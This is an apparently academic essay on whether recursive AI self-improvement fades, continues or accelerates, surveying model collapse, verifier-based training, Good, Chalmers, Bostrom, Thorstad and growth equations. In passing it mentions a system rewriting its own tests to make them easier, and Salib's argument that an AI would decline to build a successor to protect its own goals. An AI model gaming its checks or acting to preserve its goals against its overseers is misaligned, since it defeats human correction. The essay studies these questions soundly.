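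Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that Shumailov's team had discarded the old data at each generation, which developers have no reason to do. When Gerstgrasser's team kept the original human text and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. In a simplified case they could solve exactly, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value, because the contributions of successive generations shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

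A calculation by Zenil and colleagues helps to explain how a shrinking share of real data can be enough. Suppose each new model is a mixture of the real distribution P and the previous model:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1 - \alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

If the real share α goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance from P falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its original size, and tends to zero. As with the step sizes in Q-learning, the shares must add up to infinity for this to happen. The shares follow roughly this pattern when each generation adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, because human text then makes up a half, a third and a quarter of the pool.

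But avoiding collapse does not make a model better. In the mixture model, the best outcome is P itself, a model that writes exactly like its human data. And an error of at most 1.64 times the first model's is no improvement on that model. To improve the model, the loop has to favour some of the model's outputs over others.

### Why checking can help

Many answers are easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 and 97 work takes one multiplication. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap, and a model can learn from it.

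Imagine a model that answers 10% of a set of problems correctly, and a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 9 of the 10 correct ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are correct, so a successor that learns to imitate only those would be right half of the time. In general, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer:

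$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a_{\text{right}}}{a_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Here p is the success rate before the round, p′ is the rate after it, and the two a's are the rates at which the checker accepts right and wrong answers. If the checker accepts right answers at nine times the rate of wrong ones, the success rate rises from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then about 99% over three rounds. If it accepts both at the same rate, the success rate doesn't change, as in pure self-imitation.

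The example assumes that the checker's mistakes are spread evenly over the problems, but real mistakes tend to cluster. On a problem where the checker favours a particular wrong answer by 9 to 1, a model that was right half of the time is right 10% of the time after one round and about 1% after two. The loop trains the model to repeat the checker's error, yet by the checker's verdicts, it improves steadily throughout.

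A model that checks its own answers may miss its own mistakes, because its judgement comes from the same training as its answers. A vote among copies of the model has the same weakness, as the 30 coding agents showed. A model can still usefully judge its own work if it recognises good answers more often than it produces them, but the improvement stops when that advantage is gone.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, evaluates a model's proposals with tests outside the model. Gemini models propose changes to a program, a computer runs each new version and measures the result, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. It also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%. This cut total training time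 by 1%, so AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of the models it relies on.

An outside checker can be wrong as well. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested their own scoring program on 50 fixes they knew were correct, it rejected 23. They repaired it before using it, but a loop that used the original verdicts would have been training the model to avoid correct fixes. They also warn that a system allowed to rewrite its tests may make them easier instead of improving itself.

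### What has to come from outside

AlphaZero needed no new facts about the world to keep getting stronger, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best, though finding those moves is difficult.

Information theory draws the line more exactly. Zenil and colleagues use a standard result, the data-processing inequality:

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B)$$

M is some unknown fact about the world, D is a system's observations, B is its background knowledge, and Y is its conclusion. I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that no amount of thinking can yield more information about M than D and B contain.

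A system can learn more from the information it already has by thinking for longer. Suppose a prize is in one of eight boxes. The boxes together contain the three bits of information needed to locate it, but a system with time to open only four learns two bits on average. With more time, it can learn the third bit without receiving anything new.

What a loop needs depends on its subject. In chess, mathematics and some programming, the rules or a proof checker can provide feedback indefinitely, so computing power limits the loop's speed. In medicine, a model may propose a thousand drugs in an hour, but its training data won't show whether one of them lowers blood pressure if nobody has ever tried it. A person or a laboratory robot has to run the trial, so the loop can go no faster than the trials.

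Zenil and colleagues regard open-ended research as the hard case because the tests are not fixed in advance. A system that investigates something unfamiliar has to choose what to measure, and may have to improve its tests as it goes. If the same model supplies the ideas, the tests and the verdicts, a rising score may only mean that its outputs are becoming more consistent with each other. They point out that a check from outside the model doesn't have to come from a person, since an instrument or a failed experiment can also prove a model wrong.

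The paper's title makes the stronger claim that self-improvement is not near without programs, equations or other explicit models that a system can test. That may be true of a system that only imitates text, but according to the paper itself, leading systems such as Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical and do build such models.

In the scaffold experiments, people still supply the tests. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) counts the Darwin Gödel Machine's model calls, code repositories and test results as resources that the loop receives, separate from the agent code that the loop changes. Hyperagents can rewrite their method of improvement, but not the benchmark used to judge whether the new method is better. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another successor, lets the judges evolve along with the agents, but in stages, so that the standard stays fixed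 while the agents are trying to meet it.

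## Recursive self-improvement and the arguments for a limit

In the experiments so far, people supplied the tests and usually the model, so the results can't show what would happen if machines did all the work of designing their successors. The arguments about that case are mostly philosophical, and the best-known one predates the Darwin Gödel Machine by about sixty years.

### Good's argument and its hidden premise

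I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) makes the case in a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

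The third line follows from the first two, but the fourth depends on a premise that Good leaves unstated, which is that the machines' skill at design grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the next gain. Without that premise, the better machine might be only slightly better, and its own successor hardly better at all.

Good also starts with a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" starts with less ability. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), quotes Yudkowsky's 2007 definition of it as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A seed AI needs some intelligence to improve itself, but it doesn't have to match a human. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial example, since it could rewrite its scaffold but not the model's weights.

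### Chalmers's careful version

The philosopher David Chalmers splits the argument into three steps in *The Singularity* (2010). First, people will build AI at human level. Within decades of that, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", which are anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of motivation.

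The second step depends on how people build a human-level system. If they copy a brain neuron by neuron, a better copy would only be more like the original. If they build a learning program instead, they can usually improve the learning rule or train it for longer.

The third step is Good's, and Chalmers makes its hidden premise explicit. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and gives an example that shows why. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level at the 49th improvement. But if the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

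Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. His argument can use programming ability instead of a general quantity called intelligence, if better programs can write still better ones and if other abilities rise along with programming ability. This version suits the systems of 2026 better than the original, because programming ability is easier to test than intelligence. But it leaves a gap, since a system could get much better at writing training software without getting better at deciding which experiments are worth running.

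His evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in results, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is one data point from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence as such. Both objections seem right, though they show only that the thesis is unsupported, not that it is false.

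In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article. He was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, expresses the same issue as a fraction:

$$\text{Rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose a laboratory puts in 100 units of effort a year and each point of improvement takes 20, so it gains 5 points a year. If its AI system then doubles the effort to 200, but each point now takes 40, the laboratory still gains 5 points a year. If each point takes 30 instead, progress speeds up to about 6.7 points a year, and if each takes 50, it slows to 4. An intelligence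 explosion therefore requires optimisation power to grow faster than recalcitrance for a long time.

Bostrom thinks this is likely. In his model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 18 months. Thorstad mainly objects to the evidence for low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that researchers could quickly simplify the first working copy of a human brain, or that a system trained on a small collection of text could go on to read the whole Library of Congress. These gains are plausible, but each can happen only once. Developers have already achieved much of the second by training language models on enormous amounts of text.

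### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Engineers doubted unlimited self-improvement long before philosophers took it up. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop listed self-improvement among the problems to study. By the time Hall published *Self-improving AI* (2007), fifty years of attempts had failed often enough for critics to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

J. Storrs Hall sets out three arguments for the critics. First, AM, a 1970s program that looked for new mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules of thumb, both started well and then stalled. Second, chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI however long they work on it, and no human has ever shown runaway self-improvement either. Third, any learner has to favour some explanations over others before it sees the evidence, or it would learn nothing. The stronger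 these preferences, the faster it learns, but the fewer things it can learn and the more easily it gets stuck in a local optimum.

Hall replies that science as a whole has escaped these limits. An individual scientist has a poor memory, a short life and fixed habits of thought, but the scientific community has many people with different habits, so when one line of thought fails, somebody is usually trying another. If engineers can build a machine that does a scientist's work, they can build a community of such machines.

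The example of science is a good answer to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible in principle, although it shows only that science has not met an upper bound yet. It is weaker evidence for continued improvement in machines that all descend from one model, since they may lack the variety of a scientific community and fail on the same problems, as the 30 coding agents mostly did.

Hall expected a slow takeoff, partly because the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That reason is outdated, since writing code is now one of the things language models do best. His other reason, that the feedback needs a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists, still holds.

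### Intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive for long. Most of what people can do comes from language, books and tools that others made, so a brain that improved only itself would soon be limited by its surroundings. Chollet added that science already improves its own tools, yet makes roughly steady progress despite enormous growth in the number of researchers.

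The comparison with chimpanzees can also be used to argue against a limit. According to Hall, humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about 5 million years ago and still have almost the same genes. About 100,000 chimpanzees are left, while humans live all over the planet. Both species started in the same surroundings, but only humans changed theirs. A capable AI system could likewise build instruments or design experiments, and its training text already gives it much of human culture.

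Chollet's argument shows that continued progress requires a better environment as well as a better mind. The agent AdA, for example, needed a wider range of tasks to keep developing. Building laboratories takes longer than editing code, so this requirement is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't establish the level at which progress would stop.

### Harder ideas and slower steps

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that using AI researchers would not help, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

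One of his own examples weakens the conclusion. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies hired more researchers and spent more money. In a self-improvement loop, the research produces more researchers. Progress then depends on whether their supply grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next idea, which can't be inferred from the fishing comparison.

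Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. But these are Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points per decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that most measures of AI progress also depend on the choice of scale in this way, and that often nobody can say which scale is the natural one. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks people who predict exponential growth in intelligence to say what they are measuring.

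His argument from bottlenecks is that if nine-tenths of a process can run infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Training runs, chip factories and clinical trials could all be the slow tenth. Ord notes that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year. A bottleneck of this kind limits the speed of improvement, but a system that improves slowly can still end up as capable as one that improves quickly.

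The same distinction matters for the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for his argument that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Lambert applies this argument to AI laboratories in 2026. He accepts that models now do real work on their successors, but expects so much friction that he calls the process "lossy self-improvement".

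One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as the prediction error on a test set, whereas a leading model has to improve at many things at once without getting worse at others. Another is that many agents are hard to coordinate. Lambert observes that a researcher with three or four agents gets much more done, but few people can find useful daily work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could for 300. Agents also tend to produce the same ideas. Finally, computing power for research is so expensive that people will keep arguing over who gets it.

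A reader of the post replied that models can create almost unlimited useful data in mathematics, and soon will in programming. That may be true where a program can check the answers, but it doesn't help a laboratory choose between a model that is better at proofs and one that is better at conversation. A more serious objection is that Lambert describes organisations in which people assign the tasks. If models could set good tasks for other models, the limit of 30 or 40 agents per person would matter less. Lambert expects models to reach the same kind of limit, but he gives no evidence of where theirs would be.

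He forecasts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Linear growth would be slower than exponential growth, but it would not plateau. The forecast is hard to test without a scale for measuring progress. Epoch AI's index, for example, has risen in a nearly straight line, but its units are arbitrary.

### A system that declines to improve

All of these arguments concern what a system *could* do. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, asks whether it would. People worry about highly capable AI because they can't be sure that it will share their goals. Salib argues that an AI system would have the same reason to worry about its successor. (He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, and makes no claim about feelings.)

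Suppose engineers train a system to make paper clips. It makes them by bending wire, and because that always earned the reward during training, it happens to end up with the goal of bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor finds that casting paper clips is faster and ends up with the goal of casting metal. It is now a dangerous competitor for metal, so the first system would have served its own goal better by not building it.

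Engineers have seen goals shift in this way. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect keys and open chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, but during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. When the researchers gave the agent twice as many keys as chests, it still collected keys it didn't need.

Salib then asks in which order a system would learn to improve itself, recognise the risk in doing so, and ensure that a successor shares its goals. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and ensuring shared goals the hardest. Most people can understand the risk from a more capable AI, few can advance the technology, and nobody has yet worked out how to ensure that an AI shares their goals. If machines learn in the same order, a system that could improve itself would already know why it shouldn't. Progress would then pause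 at roughly human level until someone worked out how to ensure shared goals.

This would be a plateau by choice. It is a defeater in Chalmers's terms, so it doesn't contradict Good's argument. The plateau would end once a system could reliably pass on its goals, and Salib concedes that people might keep building better systems anyway. He also excludes systems that have no model of their own goals. The self-improvement loops of 2025 and 2026 may consist largely of such systems, since people order the improvements and the models carry them out. The Claude models that stopped rewriting their prompts don't support his argument either, because the reason they gave was unrelated to protecting a goal.

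### Where a ceiling could lie

Ord lists six levels at which a self-improving system might stop. The last column below adds what could raise each ceiling.

| Ceiling | Why improvement might stop there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and may be unable to predict chaotic events | Nothing |
| Physical resources | The solar system has one star, and reaching others takes a very long time | More matter and energy |
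| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A different kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use its computing power poorly | A different kind of learning program |
| Training data | Much practical knowledge exists only in people's habits and surroundings, and nobody has written it down | New observations and experience |
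| Starting system | The first system may be unable to find the next improvement | A better starting point |

Only the first of these limits is absolute, while the others apply under stated conditions. A system reaches the lowest limit first. For an agent that can edit its scaffold but not its model, that limit is set by the starting system. Ord thinks such an agent is very unlikely to take off, because scaffolds are only a small part of what makes AI better at research.

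Human researchers have raised the lower ceilings before by changing methods. When pretraining stopped producing gains, OpenAI's models kept improving through reasoning training. A self-improvement loop without people would have to find such changes itself. Lambert doubts that current systems can. If he is right, progress at a fully automated laboratory might level off sooner than at one that still employs people with unusual ideas.

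### The height of the plateau

A plateau just above the best human researchers and a plateau at Chalmers's AI++ would both confirm the prediction that AI systems level off. A team of experts could probably still follow the machines' work at the first level, but at the second they might understand no more of it than a mouse understands of chemistry.

Chalmers finds it implausible that humans are already at or near a limit on intelligence. The human brain evolved to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither restriction. AlphaZero's chess rating did plateau, but far above that of any human player.

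Even if machines plateaued at human intelligence, they could still produce far more work than people. Hall calculates that human-level software on hardware 1,000 times faster could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He assumed that ten years of falling chip prices would deliver that speed. This is less certain now that chip progress has slowed, but his comparison doesn't depend on when that speed arrives.

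The case that growth must end at some point is strong, and even Chalmers accepts it. If energy is finite, no physical process can grow without limit. But a physical limit could be far above human ability, so it gives no reason to expect a plateau in this decade or the next.

The arguments prove that growth must end soon only for loops that keep the model fixed. Harder ideas, bottlenecks and Lambert's friction slow progress but don't set a level where it stops. Diminishing returns don't always imply a ceiling. If the gain in each generation of Chalmers's example were 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would double after about 620 generations and keep rising without limit.

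Thorstad disputes predictions that self-improvement will produce growth by several factors of ten, but he doesn't claim that it will plateau early. He says that his reasons don't make an explosion physically impossible, and that ideas becoming harder to find may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He seems right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict the larger growth.

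He uses world population to warn against extending a curve. In 1960, researchers fitted a formula to past growth that gave an infinite population by 2026. The population was 4 billion in 1975, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Anyone who said in 1975 that the growth had to end was right, but on that projection the population would still almost triple first.

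## When a feedback loop fades, continues or accelerates

Researchers predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. The prediction came from a fitted curve on which doubling the population quadruples the number of people added each year. Models of recursive self-improvement (RSI) use the same kind of feedback, with the ability of AI systems in place of the number of people. The strength of the feedback determines whether growth fades, continues at a steady rate or accelerates.

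### One equation for growth

The simplest model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{r}$$

A is the ability or efficiency of AI systems, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how much a better system speeds up further improvement. Doubling A makes improvement 41% faster if r is 0.5, twice as fast if r is 1, and four times as fast if r is 2.

Suppose k is 1 per year and A starts at 1.

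| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 10 years | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

With r = 2, A follows the formula 1/(1 − t), with t in years. It reaches 100 after 0.99 years and a million about 30 seconds before the end of the year, and it goes to infinity as the year ends. The same happens in a finite time for any r above 1, but how long it takes depends heavily on r. It takes ten years with r = 1.1 and a hundred with r = 1.01.

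Progress continues even when r is below 1. With r = 0.5, A rises by 1 unit a year at the start and by 6 units a year after ten years, although its relative growth slows from 100% a year to 17%. Even with r = −1, where each gain makes the next one slower, A reaches 4.6 after ten years and 14 after a hundred. A plateau would require dA/dt to fall to zero, which can't happen in this formula. This doesn't show that research can't plateau, and Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that slightly more flexible equations level off easily.

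The formula also leaves out a kind of growth that is faster than r = 1 but slower than r > 1. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt = A ln A. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and more than 10²⁰ after three. Growth keeps accelerating, but A stays finite at every date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

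To find out whether A becomes infinite in finite time, one can add up the time that each small gain takes. If dA/dt is some function f(A), the total is

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

For A², starting from 1, the total is one year. For A ln A it is infinite.

### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models take r from the work of the economist Charles Jones, who described research in 1995 with the equation

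$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes research only 41% faster, because some of them make the same discovery or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each time A doubles, keeping the same percentage growth rate takes 2^β times as much research.

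With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent of A is 1 − β, so relative growth fades. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

AI could supply them in another way. Suppose AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, and A is the efficiency of their software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

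$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Therefore r = 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6, for example, each doubling of A makes the AI workforce 1.52 times as productive. If β is 0.4, the same percentage gain in A then takes 1.32 times as much research as it did before the doubling, so relative growth speeds up by 15%. If β is 0.9, it takes 1.87 times as much, so relative growth slows by 19%.

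Li and colleagues report that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. However, the uncertainty is wide enough to include a fading loop. A λ above 1 is also hard to reconcile with duplicated effort, since it means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress.

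Li and colleagues use these values only as an illustration. If progress starts at one doubling every 4.5 months, A becomes infinite after about 17 months. If a laboratory diverted a constant half of its AI workforce to other work, such as safety research, A would still become infinite by their formula, but after about 44 months. To turn acceleration into steady exponential growth, the diverted share would have to grow with A, reaching 47% when A is ten times its starting value and 85% when it is a thousand times that value.

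### Improvement comes in steps

These equations assume that improvement is continuous and that every gain immediately helps to produce the next. But a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before that model can do any research. Ord shows that when improvement comes in steps like this, A can't become infinite in finite time unless the steps keep getting shorter.

Take r = 2 again, but let the system improve only once a year:

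$$A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$$

Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next five years. A became infinite after one year in the smooth version, but here it is finite in every year because a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum.

The time that one turn of the loop takes is its generation time. Write Tₙ for the generation time of turn n and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. Ord proves that A becomes infinite in finite time exactly when

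$$\sum_{n} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

So the turns must shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up without limit. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit, like the sum of the step sizes in Q-learning. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years.

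Larger gains cannot make up for turns that shorten too slowly. In one hypothetical loop, turn n takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite. In a second loop, A grows by only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, while turn n takes 1/n^1.01 months. A reaches infinity in a little over eight years because the turns shorten slightly faster.

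A falling doubling time is easy to confuse with a falling generation time. In the loop that improves once a year, A doubles once in the first year and almost eleven times in the fifth, so its average doubling time falls from twelve months to about one, but each generation still takes a year.

Li and colleagues get a similar result from a smooth equation with a delay. In their model, the amount of research depends on how good AI was some months earlier, because deploying a better system takes time. Any fixed delay, however short, keeps A finite. With a three-month delay and the estimates for λ and β above, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so A would go from 100 times its starting value to 10,000 times, then to 100 million times. Their proof does not cover a system that also has some immediate feedback.

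These results rule out an infinite value, but not very rapid growth. A finite value would be little reassurance to a laboratory whose systems became three million times more efficient in five years.

### The shortest possible step

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which the steps do get shorter. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of designing them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

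$$2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 4$$

By the end of year 4 the computers are infinitely fast. Ord recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double with each generation to become infinite in a finite time. Infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total if generation n is n² times as fast as the first, but they take infinitely long if it is only n times as fast.

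Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory has to make the new chips.

| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

From then on, speed doubles four times a year, which is a steady 16-fold annual increase. The acceleration has ended even though better chips are no harder to invent than before. (In reality they are harder to invent, which would slow the loop further.)

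Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is particularly likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but the gains from this soon run out unless the slower work also progresses.

Once the generation time reaches its minimum, the growth of A depends on the gain in each turn. If every turn adds the same amount, A rises in a straight line. If every turn adds the same percentage, A grows exponentially. If the percentage keeps rising, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, growth continues to accelerate, but A never reaches infinity.

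### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord considers it quite plausible that each turn adds a fixed percentage. In that case, a single history could contain steady growth, acceleration and a plateau. He divides it into four phases, numbered from zero:

| Phase | What happens | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human researchers set the pace | Exponential |
| 1 | AI does more of the research and shortens the generation time | Faster than exponential |
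| 2 | The generation time is at its minimum | Exponential, but much steeper |
| 3 | A approaches a ceiling | Flattening towards a plateau |

For the ceiling, one can add a term to the equation for exponential growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

K is the ceiling. When A is at 1% of K, it still grows at 99% of the full relative rate, so the ceiling is barely noticeable. The relative rate falls to 50% of its full value when A reaches half of K, and to 1% when A reaches 99% of K. If A doubles every month in phase 2, it takes about 6.6 months to rise from 1% of K to half, and another 6.6 months to reach 99%. Growth that looks almost unlimited could therefore nearly stop in a little over a year.

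The order of the phases is an assumption. If the ceiling were low, A might level off while AI was still shortening the generation time, and phase 2 would never occur. If the ceiling were very high, phase 2 could multiply A many thousands of times before anything slowed it. The equation does not determine K, which depends on the kind of ceiling the system reaches first.

### Bottlenecks

A loop can also slow down because AI improves only part of what it needs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a case in which overall efficiency depends on two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

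$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

In reinforcement learning, for example, A₁ could be the efficiency of updating a model's weights and A₂ the efficiency of generating its attempts at problems. If both start at 1, each process uses 1 unit of compute, for a total of 2, so A is 0.5.

Suppose AI finds ways to generate attempts more cheaply but none to update the weights more cheaply.

| A₂ | Total cost | A | Gain over the start |
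|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 82% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Even if generating attempts took no compute, the weight updates would still take 1 unit, so overall efficiency can at most double. Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks uses the same arithmetic.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Progress is fast while AI works on the parts it can improve, then stalls until AI can improve the rest. They expect larger gains in tasks where a program can check the result using few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, than in designing new kinds of model, where testing takes more resources. A component may also be close to its limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

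Compute could also limit how much a model gains from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) suggest that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme version of this pattern, a model's ability is its training compute multiplied by either the efficiency of the algorithms or the training compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 increases ability from 10 to 100. Raising it further adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

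Another possible reason for the pattern is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected ever larger training runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones, and past progress would be a poor guide to what they could find. We can't tell from the historical record whether this explanation is right, though it matters a great deal for whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips.

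A real laboratory can add to its stock of chips, which the model holds fixed. Better AI systems bring in revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which make the next systems better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle support acceleration even if the software loop alone were too weak. They expect the economic loop to be slower, though, because data centres take time to build.

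### Adding up the feedback

With several routes from better software to further improvement, a single exponent hides too much. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities instead. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Their basic model has two routes. Better algorithms directly make the next ones easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable models, which then help with the research. To get the total, one multiplies the elasticities along each route and adds the results:

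$$E = \varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \left(\varepsilon_{\text{algorithms}\to\text{ability}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{ability}\to\text{research}}\right)$$

Growth can keep accelerating on its own only if E exceeds 1. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly speeds up research by 0.2%. It also makes models 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 1.2%. The effect through the models is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Adding the direct effect of 0.2 gives an E of 0.8, so relative growth fades. If models become more useful, so that each 1% of capability speeds up research by 1.8%, the effect through them rises to 0.9. E is then 1.1, and growth accelerates.

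The threshold is 1 because growth stays exponential when A and the speed of improvement rise by the same percentage. In the version of Jones's equation with AI researchers, the direct elasticity is 1 − β and the effect through AI adds λ, so E is 1 − β + λ, which is the same as r.

Unlike r in the simple equation, E can change over time. In the example with two processes, a 1% improvement in generating attempts initially raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once that process is ten times better, another 1% adds only 0.09%. A loop that starts above the threshold of 1 can therefore fall below it. Feedback can also become stronger as models take on more kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively put today's feedback below the threshold but think it is rising.

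A laboratory with no human researchers could still see its relative growth fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Good's argument left this possibility out. A laboratory could also, in principle, cross the threshold while people still did some of the work, if better models made the whole team productive enough.

### Narrow and broad abilities

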